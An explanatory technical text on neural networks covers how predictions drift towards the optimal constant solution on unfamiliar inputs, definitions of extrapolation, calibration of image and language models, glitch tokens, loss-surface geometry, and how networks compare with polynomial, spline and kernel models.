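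The OCS depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, it is each class's share of the training labels, which is 10% for every class in CIFAR-10. With squared error, it is the average training target. Kang and colleagues also used a Gaussian loss, for which the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the loss is high when the target is unlikely under that distribution. The OCS is then the mean and standard deviation of all the training targets, so when a network reverts to it, its output indicates high uncertainty.

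### Eight datasets and three losses

| Training data | Unfamiliar test data | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Artificially corrupted photographs | ResNet20 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Artistic renditions and sketches | ResNet50 |
| Product pictures of furniture | Photographs, clip art and art | ResNet50 |
| Two collections of broad classes | New subclasses of the same classes | ResNet18 |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users | DistilBERT, a small text transformer |
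| Images of skin lesions | Patients from other countries | ResNet34 |
| Faces labelled with ages | Blurred faces | VGG-style convolutional network |

The last two rows are regression tasks with the Gaussian loss. Kang and colleagues used the other datasets for ordinary classification with cross-entropy and for classification with an option to abstain. In the second task, the network is trained with squared error to predict the reward for each choice, which is 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

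To score unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The score is the average probability the classifier gives to the correct answer on the test inputs, which is 0.5 if the two sets look alike and 1 if it separates them perfectly. Over five training runs each, the networks' predictions were closer to the OCS on datasets with higher scores. This held for all three losses and for both images and text.

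Under the Gaussian loss, the predicted variance grew as the inputs became less familiar, as the OCS hypothesis predicts. A simpler explanation, that the outputs shrink towards zero, could account for uniform class probabilities, since equal logits give every class the same probability, but it doesn't account for this growth in variance.

The evidence for text is weaker. The Amazon reviews were the only text data, and Kang and colleagues kept only the misclassified reviews to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the predictions closer to the OCS.

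A network's predictions can also move towards the OCS without reaching it. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was less confident on images of house numbers than on its own test images, but its confidence was still far above the 10% that the OCS would give.

### Features that shrink from layer to layer

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to how the weights respond to unfamiliar features. A layer receives a feature vector φ and computes Wφ + b before its activation. A trained weight matrix W responds strongly to only a few directions, and the features of training inputs lie mostly along them. The features of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with these directions, so Wφ is shorter than it is for training inputs. The difference grows over several layers, until the output depends mainly on the biases.

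"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" tested each step of the explanation on rotated MNIST digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images. In the later layers, the product Wφ of the weights W and the input features φ became shorter as the rotation or noise increased, and less of φ lay along the directions to which W responds most. When the features at a late layer were set to zero, so that only the biases contributed, the output closely matched the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single prediction that minimises average training loss when the input is ignored. The trends were similar for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and for networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

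A theorem shows that in sufficiently deep and wide ReLU networks without biases, gradient descent with very small steps leads to weight matrices that each respond almost entirely to a single direction. If the features at any layer are nearly perpendicular to that layer's direction, the network's final output is small. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs have such features, but the theorem does not prove this.

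A second result adds one bias at the output and uses labels of −1 and +1. The bias is then proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples with the smallest margin. If these examples are split equally between the two labels, the bias is zero, which is the OCS for balanced classes. Otherwise, the result gives the sign of the bias but not its size.

Kang and colleagues found two exceptions. Adversarial MNIST digits made with the fast gradient sign method had longer feature vectors than ordinary digits in every layer, and the predictions moved away from the OCS. The same happened when they corrupted scattered pixels in the photographs of faces with impulse noise. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. In both cases the input was unfamiliar but contained more of what the weights respond to.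 The fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues are probably another exception, because their search selected images for high confidence.

### Certainty and caution in the same network

A small network can show both behaviours. It has two inputs and two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x1) and h2 = ReLU(−x1), and the gap between the logits of classes A and B is

6 h1 − 6 h2 − 1.4.

The class A training examples are all at (1, 0) and the class B examples are all at (−1, 0), with 80% of the examples in class B. When both hidden units are zero, only the bias of −1.4 remains. This is about ln(0.2/0.8), so the network gives A a probability of 20%, which is the OCS.

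| Input | Length of (h1, h2) | Logit gap | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 4.6 | 99% |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | −7.4 | 0.06% |
| (0.1, 0.995) | 0.1 | −0.8 | 31% |
| (2, 19.9) | 2 | 10.6 | 99.998% |

The third input is as long as a training input, but it points mostly in a direction that the weights filter out, so the bias dominates. The fourth is the third multiplied by 20. This makes its features twice as long as those of a training input, and the network gives A a probability of almost 1.

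The proof that confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray relies on this kind of scaling. Kang and colleagues instead kept pixels and words within their normal range and changed the content, and their theory assumes inputs of length at most 1, so the two results are compatible. But Hein and colleagues' test with scaled noise showed that staying within the valid range doesn't guarantee caution.

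Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results partly by pointing out that softmax probabilities cannot diverge and that normalisation layers bound the activations. Neither fact is enough to explain the drift, because a bounded probability could just as well approach 1, and the features also shrank in networks without normalisation. They argue more convincingly that a plausible constant attracts less suspicion than a prediction that diverges to an absurd value, although neither comes from the right rule.

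Reverting to the OCS is cautious only if the OCS is a cautious prediction. If 99% of the scans in a training set are healthy, the OCS is to predict "healthy" with 99% confidence, which is dangerous for an unfamiliar scan. In the task with an abstain option, the OCS for CIFAR-10 favors abstaining, because it predicts a reward of 0 for abstaining and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for naming any class. The networks trained to predict rewards abstained more often as the images became less familiar, and they earned more reward than standard classifiers, which almost never abstained.

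### Is every test image an extrapolation?

Kang and colleagues call inputs unfamiliar if a classifier can distinguish them from the training data. A common geometric definition instead uses the convex hull of the training set, which contains every weighted average of training points. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation as prediction inside the hull and extrapolation as prediction outside it. They argue that, by this definition, models almost always extrapolate when the data have more than about 100 dimensions.

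Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. A new point is likely to fall inside the convex hull of the training set only if the set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is about 10^13 for d = 100. The same problem occurs with the features of a pretrained ResNet18. With 10 of the 512 features, chosen at random, 92% of CIFAR test images lay inside the hull of the training images, but the share fell to 21% with 20 features and practically zero with 30. Since models do well on these test images, the researchers conclude that being outside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model generalises.

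A circle of radius 1 with a training point at every degree shows why. A new point on the circle, halfway between two neighbours, is outside the convex hull but only 0.009 from the nearest training point, while the centre is inside the hull but 1 unit from every training point.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that the features vary along a few curved dimensions, and that we should compute the hull in those dimensions. He trained autoencoders to compress the 128 units of a network's last hidden layer into a few numbers. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in this compressed space most test images lay inside the hull. With 16 numbers only about half did, so he could compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training point as predictors of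 errors. In most of the networks, distance predicted errors better.

Balestriero and colleagues had already raised an objection to the compressed hull. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight standard methods. Many corners then appeared to be surrounded by others. So whether a test image counts as interpolation depends on the space we choose. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) defends the hull as the dividing line between interpolation and extrapolation, because interpolation alone cannot explain a classification outside the hull. This is true by definition, but the distance to the data is more useful for predicting errors.

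The direction of an input from the training data matters as well as its distance. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) reserves "extrapolation" for points outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull, the smallest flat space that contains all the data. It uses "hyperpolation" for points outside the affine hull. In the two-input network, the training data lie on a line. The network gives A a probability of 99.998% at (2, 0), which is further along that line, but its output is close to the OCS at (0.1, 0.995), which is off the line.

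### Confidence in larger image models

Most tests of larger models compare confidence with accuracy and do not measure how far predictions are from the optimal constant solution (OCS). The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps.

*Beyond Overconfidence* compares three newer image models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it, 95 of them with artificial corruptions. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, expected calibration error rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer ones. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in all six models, which partly corrected the newer ones because they had started out underconfident.

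Their confidence must also have fallen in absolute terms. On ImageNet-A, a much harder set of photographs, accuracy dropped sharply but the newer models' ECE stayed roughly stable. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, which was 0.094 for ConvNeXt on ordinary ImageNet, so confidence must have dropped almost as far as accuracy. This agrees with the drift that Kang and colleagues describe, but it doesn't show that the predictions approach the OCS.

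*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for an untuned model that matches images with text. On the "novel" classes of ten specialised benchmarks, the model had an average accuracy of 74.3% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.4%. These classes are new only to the versions tuned on the other classes. The untuned model may have originally been trained on similar images, so this is weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

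### What language models state and compute

Researchers can compute a language model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to possible next words, or ask the model to state its confidence in its answer. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, to state their confidence on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy was 79%.

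In one set, the models had to guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. Life tables gave the true probability. For the one-year range, the models' stated confidence fell to 34.2%, but the guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right.

Individual models differ widely from the average. Michael and colleagues measured the slope at which overconfidence rises with difficulty. For a model whose guesses are nearly optimal, a slope of 0 means that stated confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and a slope of 1 means that it doesn't change with difficulty. The slope was 0.05 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 0.996 for the older chat model Claude Haiku 3. It averaged 0.17 across five reasoning models and 0.73 across six chat models. But the questions are hard because lifespans are unpredictable,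 so the slope shows how models respond to known uncertainty more than how they respond to unfamiliar content.

Changing the language or subject comes closer to a distribution shift. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested calibration methods on maths problems in languages other than those used to fit them. Computed confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.14, which the paper's own method reduced to 0.08. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to give calibrated confidence on maths, then tested them on science and trivia questions. The training helped, but confidence still didn't match accuracy. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), models tuned on human preferences were clearly overconfident under distribution shift whenever their confidence was medium or high. Confidence may well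 have fallen in these tests, but not far enough to match accuracy.

### Rare tokens

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and look up a learned vector, or embedding, for each. Some tokens occur too rarely in the training text for their embeddings to become stable. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes "glitch tokens", which make a model produce erratic output, to this instability. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome". A model correctly described an icon library when there was a space after "fort", but without the space the text became a glitch token and the model described a game about building forts.

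Tang and colleagues asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. On average, the models failed at least one task on 14.9% of tokens, including 17.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 11.9% for the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Miscounting the characters was enough to count as a failure, so the share of tokens that produce nonsense in ordinary use may be much lower. Replacing each of these "glitch tokens" with a well-chosen sequence of normal tokens for the same text fixed 85% of them, which means that in most cases the model could handle the text but not the token.

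A model's next-token probabilities can reflect uncertainty even when its text is not cautious. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) searched for glitch tokens by looking for tokens after which the model's next-token probabilities were most spread out. On average, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it picked were glitch tokens. But a model generating text has to choose a next token however evenly the probabilities are spread, and then continue from that choice. A reader who sees only the answer about building forts cannot tell how uncertain the model was.

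## What does the loss surface of a neural network look like?

Many functions can fit the same training data, and the one a network learns depends partly on the loss surface that gradient descent moves down. Even a network with two parameters has a loss surface that shares several features with those of large networks. One such network is y = abx, which has one input, one hidden unit without an activation, and one output. If it is trained on a single example with x = 1 and y = 1, its loss is (ab − 1)². *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) starts from the same case, apart from a factor of ½.

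The loss (ab − 1)² is zero wherever ab = 1. These points form two separate curves, one with a and b both positive and one with both negative. The derivatives of the loss are 2(ab − 1)b with respect to a and 2(ab − 1)a with respect to b. Both are zero on the two curves and also at the origin, where the loss is 1. Moving away from the origin along a = b = t, the loss is (1 − t²)², which falls at first. Along a = −b = t, it is (1 + t²)², which rises. The origin is therefore a saddle point, shaped like a mountain pass.

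The surface is not convex. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have a loss of 0, but the origin, halfway between them, has a loss of 1. On a convex surface, the loss at the midpoint would be no higher than the average of the two, which is 0. The model is linear in x, so the non-convexity comes entirely from multiplying a by b. If a single weight c replaced ab, the loss would be (c − 1)², which is convex.

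With very small steps, gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant, because a² and b² both change at the rate −4(ab − 1)ab. The starting point therefore determines which minimum gradient descent reaches. It ends near (1.27, 0.79) if it starts at (1, 0) and near (3.02, 0.33) if it starts at (3, 0), and both minima give the same function, y = x.

### Many copies of the same function

The weights on either side of a ReLU unit can be rescaled without changing the function, like a and b in y = abx. Each hidden unit adds one direction along which the loss stays constant, so in a network with two hidden layers of 50 units each, a minimum normally belongs to a flat set with at least 100 dimensions.

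Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of 50 units can be ordered in about 3 × 10^64 ways, and two such layers in about 10^129, so the same function normally appears at that many separate places on the surface.

These copies also show why the loss surface of any useful network can't be convex. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of 50 units, and we average the weights of its best solution over every ordering of those units. This makes all 50 units identical, so the averaged network is equivalent to one with a single hidden unit. If the surface were convex, the averaged network's loss would be as low as the best solution's, and one hidden unit would fit the data as well as 50.

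### Linear networks have saddles but no bad minima

A critical point is a point where all first derivatives of the loss are zero. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, usually shows what kind of critical point it is. If all its eigenvalues are positive, the surface curves upwards in every direction and the point is a local minimum. A negative eigenvalue means that the surface curves downwards in some direction.

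Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, found all the critical points of a linear network with one hidden layer and squared error. Suppose the network has to reproduce its input through a single hidden unit, and the input has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1. The hidden unit can preserve only one direction of the input. If it preserves the first coordinate, the average squared error is 1, the variance of the missing coordinate. If it preserves the second, the error is 4. This second solution is a critical point but not a local minimum, because turning the direction towards the first coordinate by an angle θ lowers the error to 4 − 3 sin² θ.

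With n inputs and p hidden units, every choice of p of the n principal directions gives a critical point. Only the choice with the largest variances is a minimum, and the others are saddles. For n = 10 and p = 3, that makes one minimum and 119 saddles, not counting their equivalent copies or the saddles where the network uses fewer than three directions. In a related paper, Baldi pointed out that saddles with a lower loss are harder to escape, because fewer directions lead down. If we number the ten directions from largest variance to smallest, we can improve the choice 8, 9, 10 by swapping any of its three directions for any of the seven unused ones, which gives 21 possible swaps, but we can improve the choice 1, 2, 4 only by replacing 4 with 3.

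*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) extended the result to linear networks of any depth and width, again for squared error. It also proved that deeper networks have saddles where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. For example, in the model y = abcx, all second derivatives of the loss (abc − 1)² are zero at the origin, so the surface there is much flatter than for y = abx. When every parameter is 0.1, the magnitude of each first derivative is about 0.2 with two parameters, 0.02 with three, and 0.000000002 with ten. Gradient descent that starts near such a saddle can take a very long time to leave.

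### Are bad local minima rare in nonlinear networks?

Baldi and Hornik studied the linear case because simulations suggested that local minima caused little trouble, but nobody had proved it. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues argued that saddles are a greater difficulty than local minima in nonlinear networks too. They noted that the plateaus around saddles can slow training so much that it appears to have reached a local minimum.

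A rough calculation shows why high dimensions favour saddles. If the sign of each Hessian eigenvalue were an independent coin flip, a critical point with 100 parameters would be a local minimum with probability 2^−100, or about 10^−30. The eigenvalues of an actual Hessian are not independent, but theory suggests a similar pattern for random Gaussian functions: critical points far above the global minimum are almost always saddles, and nearly all local minima are close to the global minimum in value.

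Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to derive this pattern for ReLU networks. They wrote the output as a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input times the weights along it, or nothing if one of its units is inactive. With 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and one output, there are 1.96 million paths. Four assumptions then turn the loss into the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physical model of a disordered magnet:

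- Each path has its own independent Gaussian input, although in this example 2,500 paths share each input.
- Every path is active with the same probability, whatever the input.
- Many weights are redundant, and the distinct ones occur about equally often in all combinations.
- The squares of the weights have a fixed sum.

In a large spin glass of this kind, the lowest critical points lie in a band just above the global minimum, and the number of local minima outside the band falls exponentially with size. But the assumptions are hard to defend. Choromanska and colleagues call them "possibly unrealistic", and Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, say that the first and third remain unverified for practical networks. The second assumption removes an essential property of real ReLU networks, which are nonlinear because different inputs activate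 different units. If the active paths do not depend on the input, averaging over them leaves an output that is linear in the inputs.

*The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) extended the calculation beyond ReLU. This tests how much the result depends on the choice of activation, but it doesn't test the other assumptions. Experiments provide better evidence. Choromanska and colleagues found that most local minima of large networks performed about equally well on test data, while small networks were more likely to end in a poor one.

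### How width helps

Some nonlinear networks provably have bad local minima, as Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) note in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. A simple example is the model ReLU(wx), trained on the same example as before. When w is negative, the output is zero, so the loss is always 1 and the surface is flat. No nearby point has a lower loss, so every negative w is a local minimum, and gradient descent that starts there never moves.

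If a network adds up the outputs of m such units, training gets stuck only if all m weights start out negative. For random signs, the probability of this is 2^−m, or about 0.1% for ten units. The bad minima exist at every width, but wider networks are less likely to start training in one.

We can also leave these minima along a path where the loss never increases. If we raise w from −1 to 1, the loss stays at 1 until w = 0 and then falls to 0. Many theorems about wide networks show only that such a path exists from every point, not that every local minimum is global. Huang and Deng describe a proof that in sufficiently large deep networks with piecewise-linear activations, the points with loss below any given value form a single connected set. Furman and colleagues caution that proofs of this kind require far more parameters than data.

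In *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Ding, Li and Sun (2026) examined what happens to a critical point when a network grows. They studied networks with one hidden layer, a smooth activation and squared error. Replacing a hidden unit with two copies that have the same incoming weights, and dividing its output weight v between them as λv and (1 − λ)v, leaves the network's function unchanged for every λ, including negative values and values above 1. One critical point of the small network therefore becomes a line of critical points in the larger one.

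To find out which of these points are minima, suppose the unit has a single incoming weight, and shift this weight by (1 − λ)u in the first copy and by −λu in the second. To first order the two shifts cancel, and the remaining change in the loss is

½ λ(1 − λ) M u²,

where M depends on the network's errors and on the curvature of the activation. If M is positive, the loss rises for λ between 0 and 1 and falls outside that range. If M is negative, it is the other way round. Either way, part of the line consists of saddles. With several incoming weights, M is a matrix, and if it has eigenvalues of both signs, the whole line consists of saddles. Ding and colleagues prove the general result: splitting a unit at a nondegenerate local minimum gives either a mixture of minima and saddles or only saddles, and splitting a unit at a saddle gives only saddles.

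Widening a network can therefore leave a bad minimum in place but connect it, along a line of constant loss, to saddles from which the loss can fall. However, gradient descent has no slope to follow along that line, so training may not reach the saddles.

### A surface without bad minima can still be hard

Even if a surface has no bad local minima, training may take impractically long. The standard example is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the relevant input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Small ReLU networks can compute the parity of any subset of n bits. But if the subset is unknown, the number of gradient descent steps needed to learn the parity function grows faster than any power of n in the worst case.

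Furman and colleagues studied this problem in tree tensor networks, which multiply their inputs together step by step along the branches of a tree. These networks can also represent parity. They prove that, for squared error and any target the network can represent, a local minimum is global if its parameters have the smallest norm among all parameters that give the same function. From every non-optimal point, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way.

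The surface is nevertheless extremely flat around one saddle, where the network has partly learned the parity of n bits. Within a small distance r of the saddle, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). For 32 bits this factor is r^17, or 10^−17 at r = 0.1. The saddle at the origin of y = abcx is flat in a similar way, but less so.

The result does not carry over directly to ordinary networks, and Furman and colleagues show that bad minima can return when they relax the conditions. They suggest, but do not prove, that flat saddles make parity hard to learn. The parity example still shows that a lack of bad minima can't fully explain why training usually works, because the same theorem covers targets that gradient descent can't learn in reasonable time. Practical targets must also have some property that makes them easier to learn than parity.

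### Two-dimensional slices

To draw a loss surface, researchers choose a point θ in parameter space and two directions u and v, then compute the loss at θ + pu + qv for a grid of values of p and q. *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard, 2026) reviews the usual choices, which include random directions, eigenvectors of the Hessian, and planes through several solutions. *Visualizing the loss landscape of neural nets* (Li et al., 2018) used such slices. According to *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026), this line of work established that the curvature around a solution depends on the training method.

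A slice can make a saddle look like a minimum. In the model y = abx, the slice along a = −b has its lowest point at the origin, although the loss falls away from the origin along a = b. In high dimensions, random slices are likely to miss such a direction. Suppose the Hessian has 99 eigenvalues of 1 and one of −10. The average curvature along a random direction is the mean of the eigenvalues, 0.89, and fewer than 1% of random directions curve downwards.

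Slices also depend on how the weights are scaled. The minima (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, but the second looks much steeper when the steps are of equal length.

Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard applied these methods to networks that learn to satisfy a physical equation instead of fitting data. The loss surfaces appeared smooth and convex near the solution. They based this finding on slices and other measurements, including the Hessian's eigenvalues.

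### A few steep directions and many flat ones

At a minimum of (ab − 1)², the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 0 along the curve of minima and an eigenvalue of 2(a² + b²) perpendicular to it. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and here it is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1).

In the Hessians of large networks, most eigenvalues are close to zero and a few are large and positive. This is partly because the networks have so many parameters. Suppose a network with p parameters and one output fits n examples exactly under squared error. If p is larger than n, at least p − n independent directions in parameter space leave all n outputs unchanged to first order, so at least p − n eigenvalues are exactly zero. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, that is at least 950,000 eigenvalues. In ReLU networks, some of these directions stay flat over long distances because units can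 be rescaled without changing the outputs.

Exact fits are an idealisation. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard note that Hessians often also have some negative eigenvalues. So training can stop at a point that isn't a local minimum. Huang and Deng add that the path of training lies mostly along the few steep directions.

### Low-loss paths between solutions

The two curves of minima of (ab − 1)² are separate, and any path between them must reach a loss of at least 1. Adding a second hidden unit changes the loss to (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 1)² and removes this barrier. For example, suppose the first unit starts at (1, 1) and the second at (0, 0). The first can move gradually to (0, 0) while the second moves to (1, 1), and then the first can move on to (−1, −1) while the second returns to (0, 0). If the two products sum to 1 throughout, the loss stays at zero, although the straight line between the same two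 ends passes through a loss of 1.

In real networks, similar paths connect separately trained solutions with almost no rise in loss, a finding called mode connectivity. Huang and Deng conclude that the surface consists more of wide, connected valleys than of separate basins.

Yu and Morozov measured how the barriers depend on the optimiser. They trained four small networks on MNIST, with tens of thousands of parameters each, using either gradient descent on batches of 64 images or a quasi-Newton method, which estimates curvature from the full training set. For each network and method, they kept 48 solutions out of 75 runs and picked 300 pairs of them. To find a path between two solutions, they started with a straight line, added ten sine waves, and adjusted the waves to lower the loss at 50 points along the path. They defined the height of the path as the highest loss at any of these points.

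In three of the four networks, the barriers between gradient descent solutions were lower than those between quasi-Newton solutions. The exception was an autoencoder. The quasi-Newton solutions were further apart and had a lower training loss. Both methods search the same surface, so the results differ because the methods reach different parts of it. The experiment can't separate the effect of using curvature from that of small, noisy batches, because the methods differed in both. The measured heights are only upper limits on the true barriers, since a better search might find a lower path.

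Some of the barriers on straight lines between solutions come from the order of the hidden units. In the model with two units, the solution that uses only the first unit and the one that uses only the second differ only in the order of the units. But halfway between them all four parameters are ½, so the output at x = 1 is ½ instead of 1 and the loss is ¼. If we first swap the units of one solution, the two solutions coincide and the barrier disappears.

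Entezari and co-authors conjectured that reordering the units is enough to connect any two solutions of a network by a straight line of low loss. Huang and Deng report that Ainsworth and co-authors largely confirmed this for solutions from independent runs of gradient descent on small batches. The surface may then be essentially one large basin and its reordered copies, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from one kind of optimiser. The higher barriers between Yu and Morozov's quasi-Newton solutions, found along paths that were not straight and did not involve reordering, are also a reason for caution.

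### The edge of stability

The textbook *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) describes the loss surfaces of classifiers as "cliffs-and-plateaus". When the weights are large, a sigmoid output is close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere, so changing the weights hardly changes the loss until the boundary between the classes crosses a training example. Gradient descent needs large steps on the plateaus and small ones near the cliffs, so a fixed step size is a compromise. Reed and Marks warned that their pictures came from small training sets and that other surfaces might be smoother.

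Near a minimum, the curvature limits the step size. In a direction with curvature λ, the slope at distance z from the minimum is λz, so a step of size s changes the distance to (1 − sλ)z. The distance shrinks if λ is below 2/s, but if λ is above 2/s, every step overshoots the minimum and ends up further away on the other side. With s = 0.01, gradient descent therefore can't settle at a minimum with a sharpness above 200.

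The two-parameter model shows where it may go instead. With s = 0.1, the limit is 20, and the minimum at (4, 0.25) has a sharpness of about 32. Starting close by, at (4, 0.3), the error ab − 1 takes the values

0.2, −0.44, 0.97, −2.1, 4.2, −5.7, −0.23

and then shrinks to zero, as a and b settle near 0.75 and 1.33. The sharpness there is only 4.7. Each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − 4s²(ab − 1)², so the large errors make a and b more equal in size, and minima where they are more equal are less sharp.

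Large networks reach the limit even if they start well below it. Huang and Deng explain that when gradient descent uses the full training set at every step, the sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/s, a regime called the edge of stability. Beyond that point, overshooting lowers the sharpness again through the third-order terms of the loss, much as in the small model. However, large networks stay close to the limit, unlike the small model, which ended far below it.

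With small batches, gradient noise usually keeps the sharpness below 2/s, where s is the step size. The sharpness of a trained network therefore depends partly on the step size and batch size. Rescaling the weights can also change the sharpness from 4 to 200 without changing the function, so sharpness alone can't measure how smoothly the network's output varies with its input.

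## How do neural networks compare with polynomials, splines and kernels?

The loss surface of y = abx is non-convex because the model multiplies its parameters together. Many older models avoid this because they are weighted sums of fixed functions:

f(x) = c_1 φ_1(x) + … + c_m φ_m(x).

In a polynomial, the fixed functions are powers of x. A spline consists of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots, and its fixed functions are small bumps or ramps attached to the knots. In a kernel model, each function measures how close x is to a fixed centre, usually a training input.

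### A convex surface and its price

Let Φ be the matrix with entries φ_j(x_i), one row per training input and one column per function. The average squared loss over n examples with targets y, and its Hessian, are

L(c) = ‖Φc − y‖² / n

H = 2ΦᵀΦ / n.

The curvature in any direction v is vᵀHv = 2‖Φv‖²/n, which is never negative, so the loss is a convex quadratic. The Hessian depends on the inputs but not on the targets, which only move the minimum and change its height. But in the model y = abx, trained on x = 1 with target t, the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 2t and −2t, so the target does affect the curvature.

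But a convex surface can still be very hard to descend. Suppose we fit a parabola using the functions 1, x and x², with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of x^j times x^k is 1/(j + k + 1), so half the Hessian is the matrix

| | 1 | x | x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| x | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| x² | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

Its eigenvalues are about 1.41, 0.12 and 0.0027. The ratio of the largest to the smallest, called the condition number, is 524. The surface is a long, narrow valley because the three functions look alike on this interval and can nearly cancel each other. For example, the coefficients of 1 − 6x + 6x² form a vector of length 8.5, but the function's root mean square value is only 0.45.

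The steepest direction limits the step size of gradient descent, so progress along the flattest direction is slow. If each step is just long enough to reach the minimum in the steepest direction, halving the error in the flattest direction takes about 360 steps. For a polynomial of degree 9, the condition number is 1.6 × 10^13, and halving the error takes about 10^13 steps. Solving the linear equations directly avoids gradient descent, but rounding errors can make the coefficients very inaccurate.

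The cause is the choice of basis. Legendre polynomials are combinations of the same powers, so the model can still represent the same functions, but they are chosen so that the average product of any two different ones is zero. If we scale them to equal size, the condition number is 1 and gradient descent can reach the minimum in one step.

### Moving the knots makes the surface non-convex

Models other than neural networks can also have non-convex losses. One example is a single Gaussian bump exp(−(x − c)²) with an adjustable centre c, trained on one data point with x = 0 and target 1. Its squared error is 0 at c = 0, 0.96 at c = 2 and almost exactly 1 at c = 4. If the loss were convex, its value at c = 2 could be at most 0.5, the average of the values at c = 0 and c = 4.

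Conversely, a network can have a convex loss when only its output weights change. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, study ReLU networks of this kind, with one hidden layer and fixed inner weights and biases. Such a network is a weighted sum of fixed functions, so the non-convexity comes from adapting the functions to the data.

Adaptation can be worth this difficulty. DeVore and colleagues explain that a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer is essentially a linear spline with movable knots. They cite powers such as √x as functions that need many knots near zero. If √x is approximated by 100 straight pieces between 0 and 1, equally spaced knots give a maximum error of 0.025, while placing the knots at (j/100)^4, for j from 0 to 100, brings it below 0.00005.

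### Very wide networks behave like a fixed basis

A very wide network in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime also has an almost convex loss. Suppose the network has 10,000 hidden units and the usual scaling for this theory, in which a change of 1 in a parameter typically changes the output by about 0.01. If 10,000 parameters each move by 0.01 in the helpful direction, the output changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Training can therefore fit the data while every parameter stays close to its initial value, and over such short distances the output is nearly linear in the parameters:

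f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ψ(x)·(θ − θ₀).

As before, ψ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, here taken at the start of training. Its entries serve as the fixed functions φ_j, so the squared loss is again nearly a convex quadratic. This explains why gradient descent can fit the training data even though the loss surface is not convex elsewhere.

The drawback is that the network's kinks hardly move, so they can't adapt to the target by gathering where it bends most. Like any kernel model, the network also builds its prediction from one fixed function K(x, x_i) per training input. How much this limits the network depends on how many fixed functions a good approximation requires.

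### The curse of dimensionality

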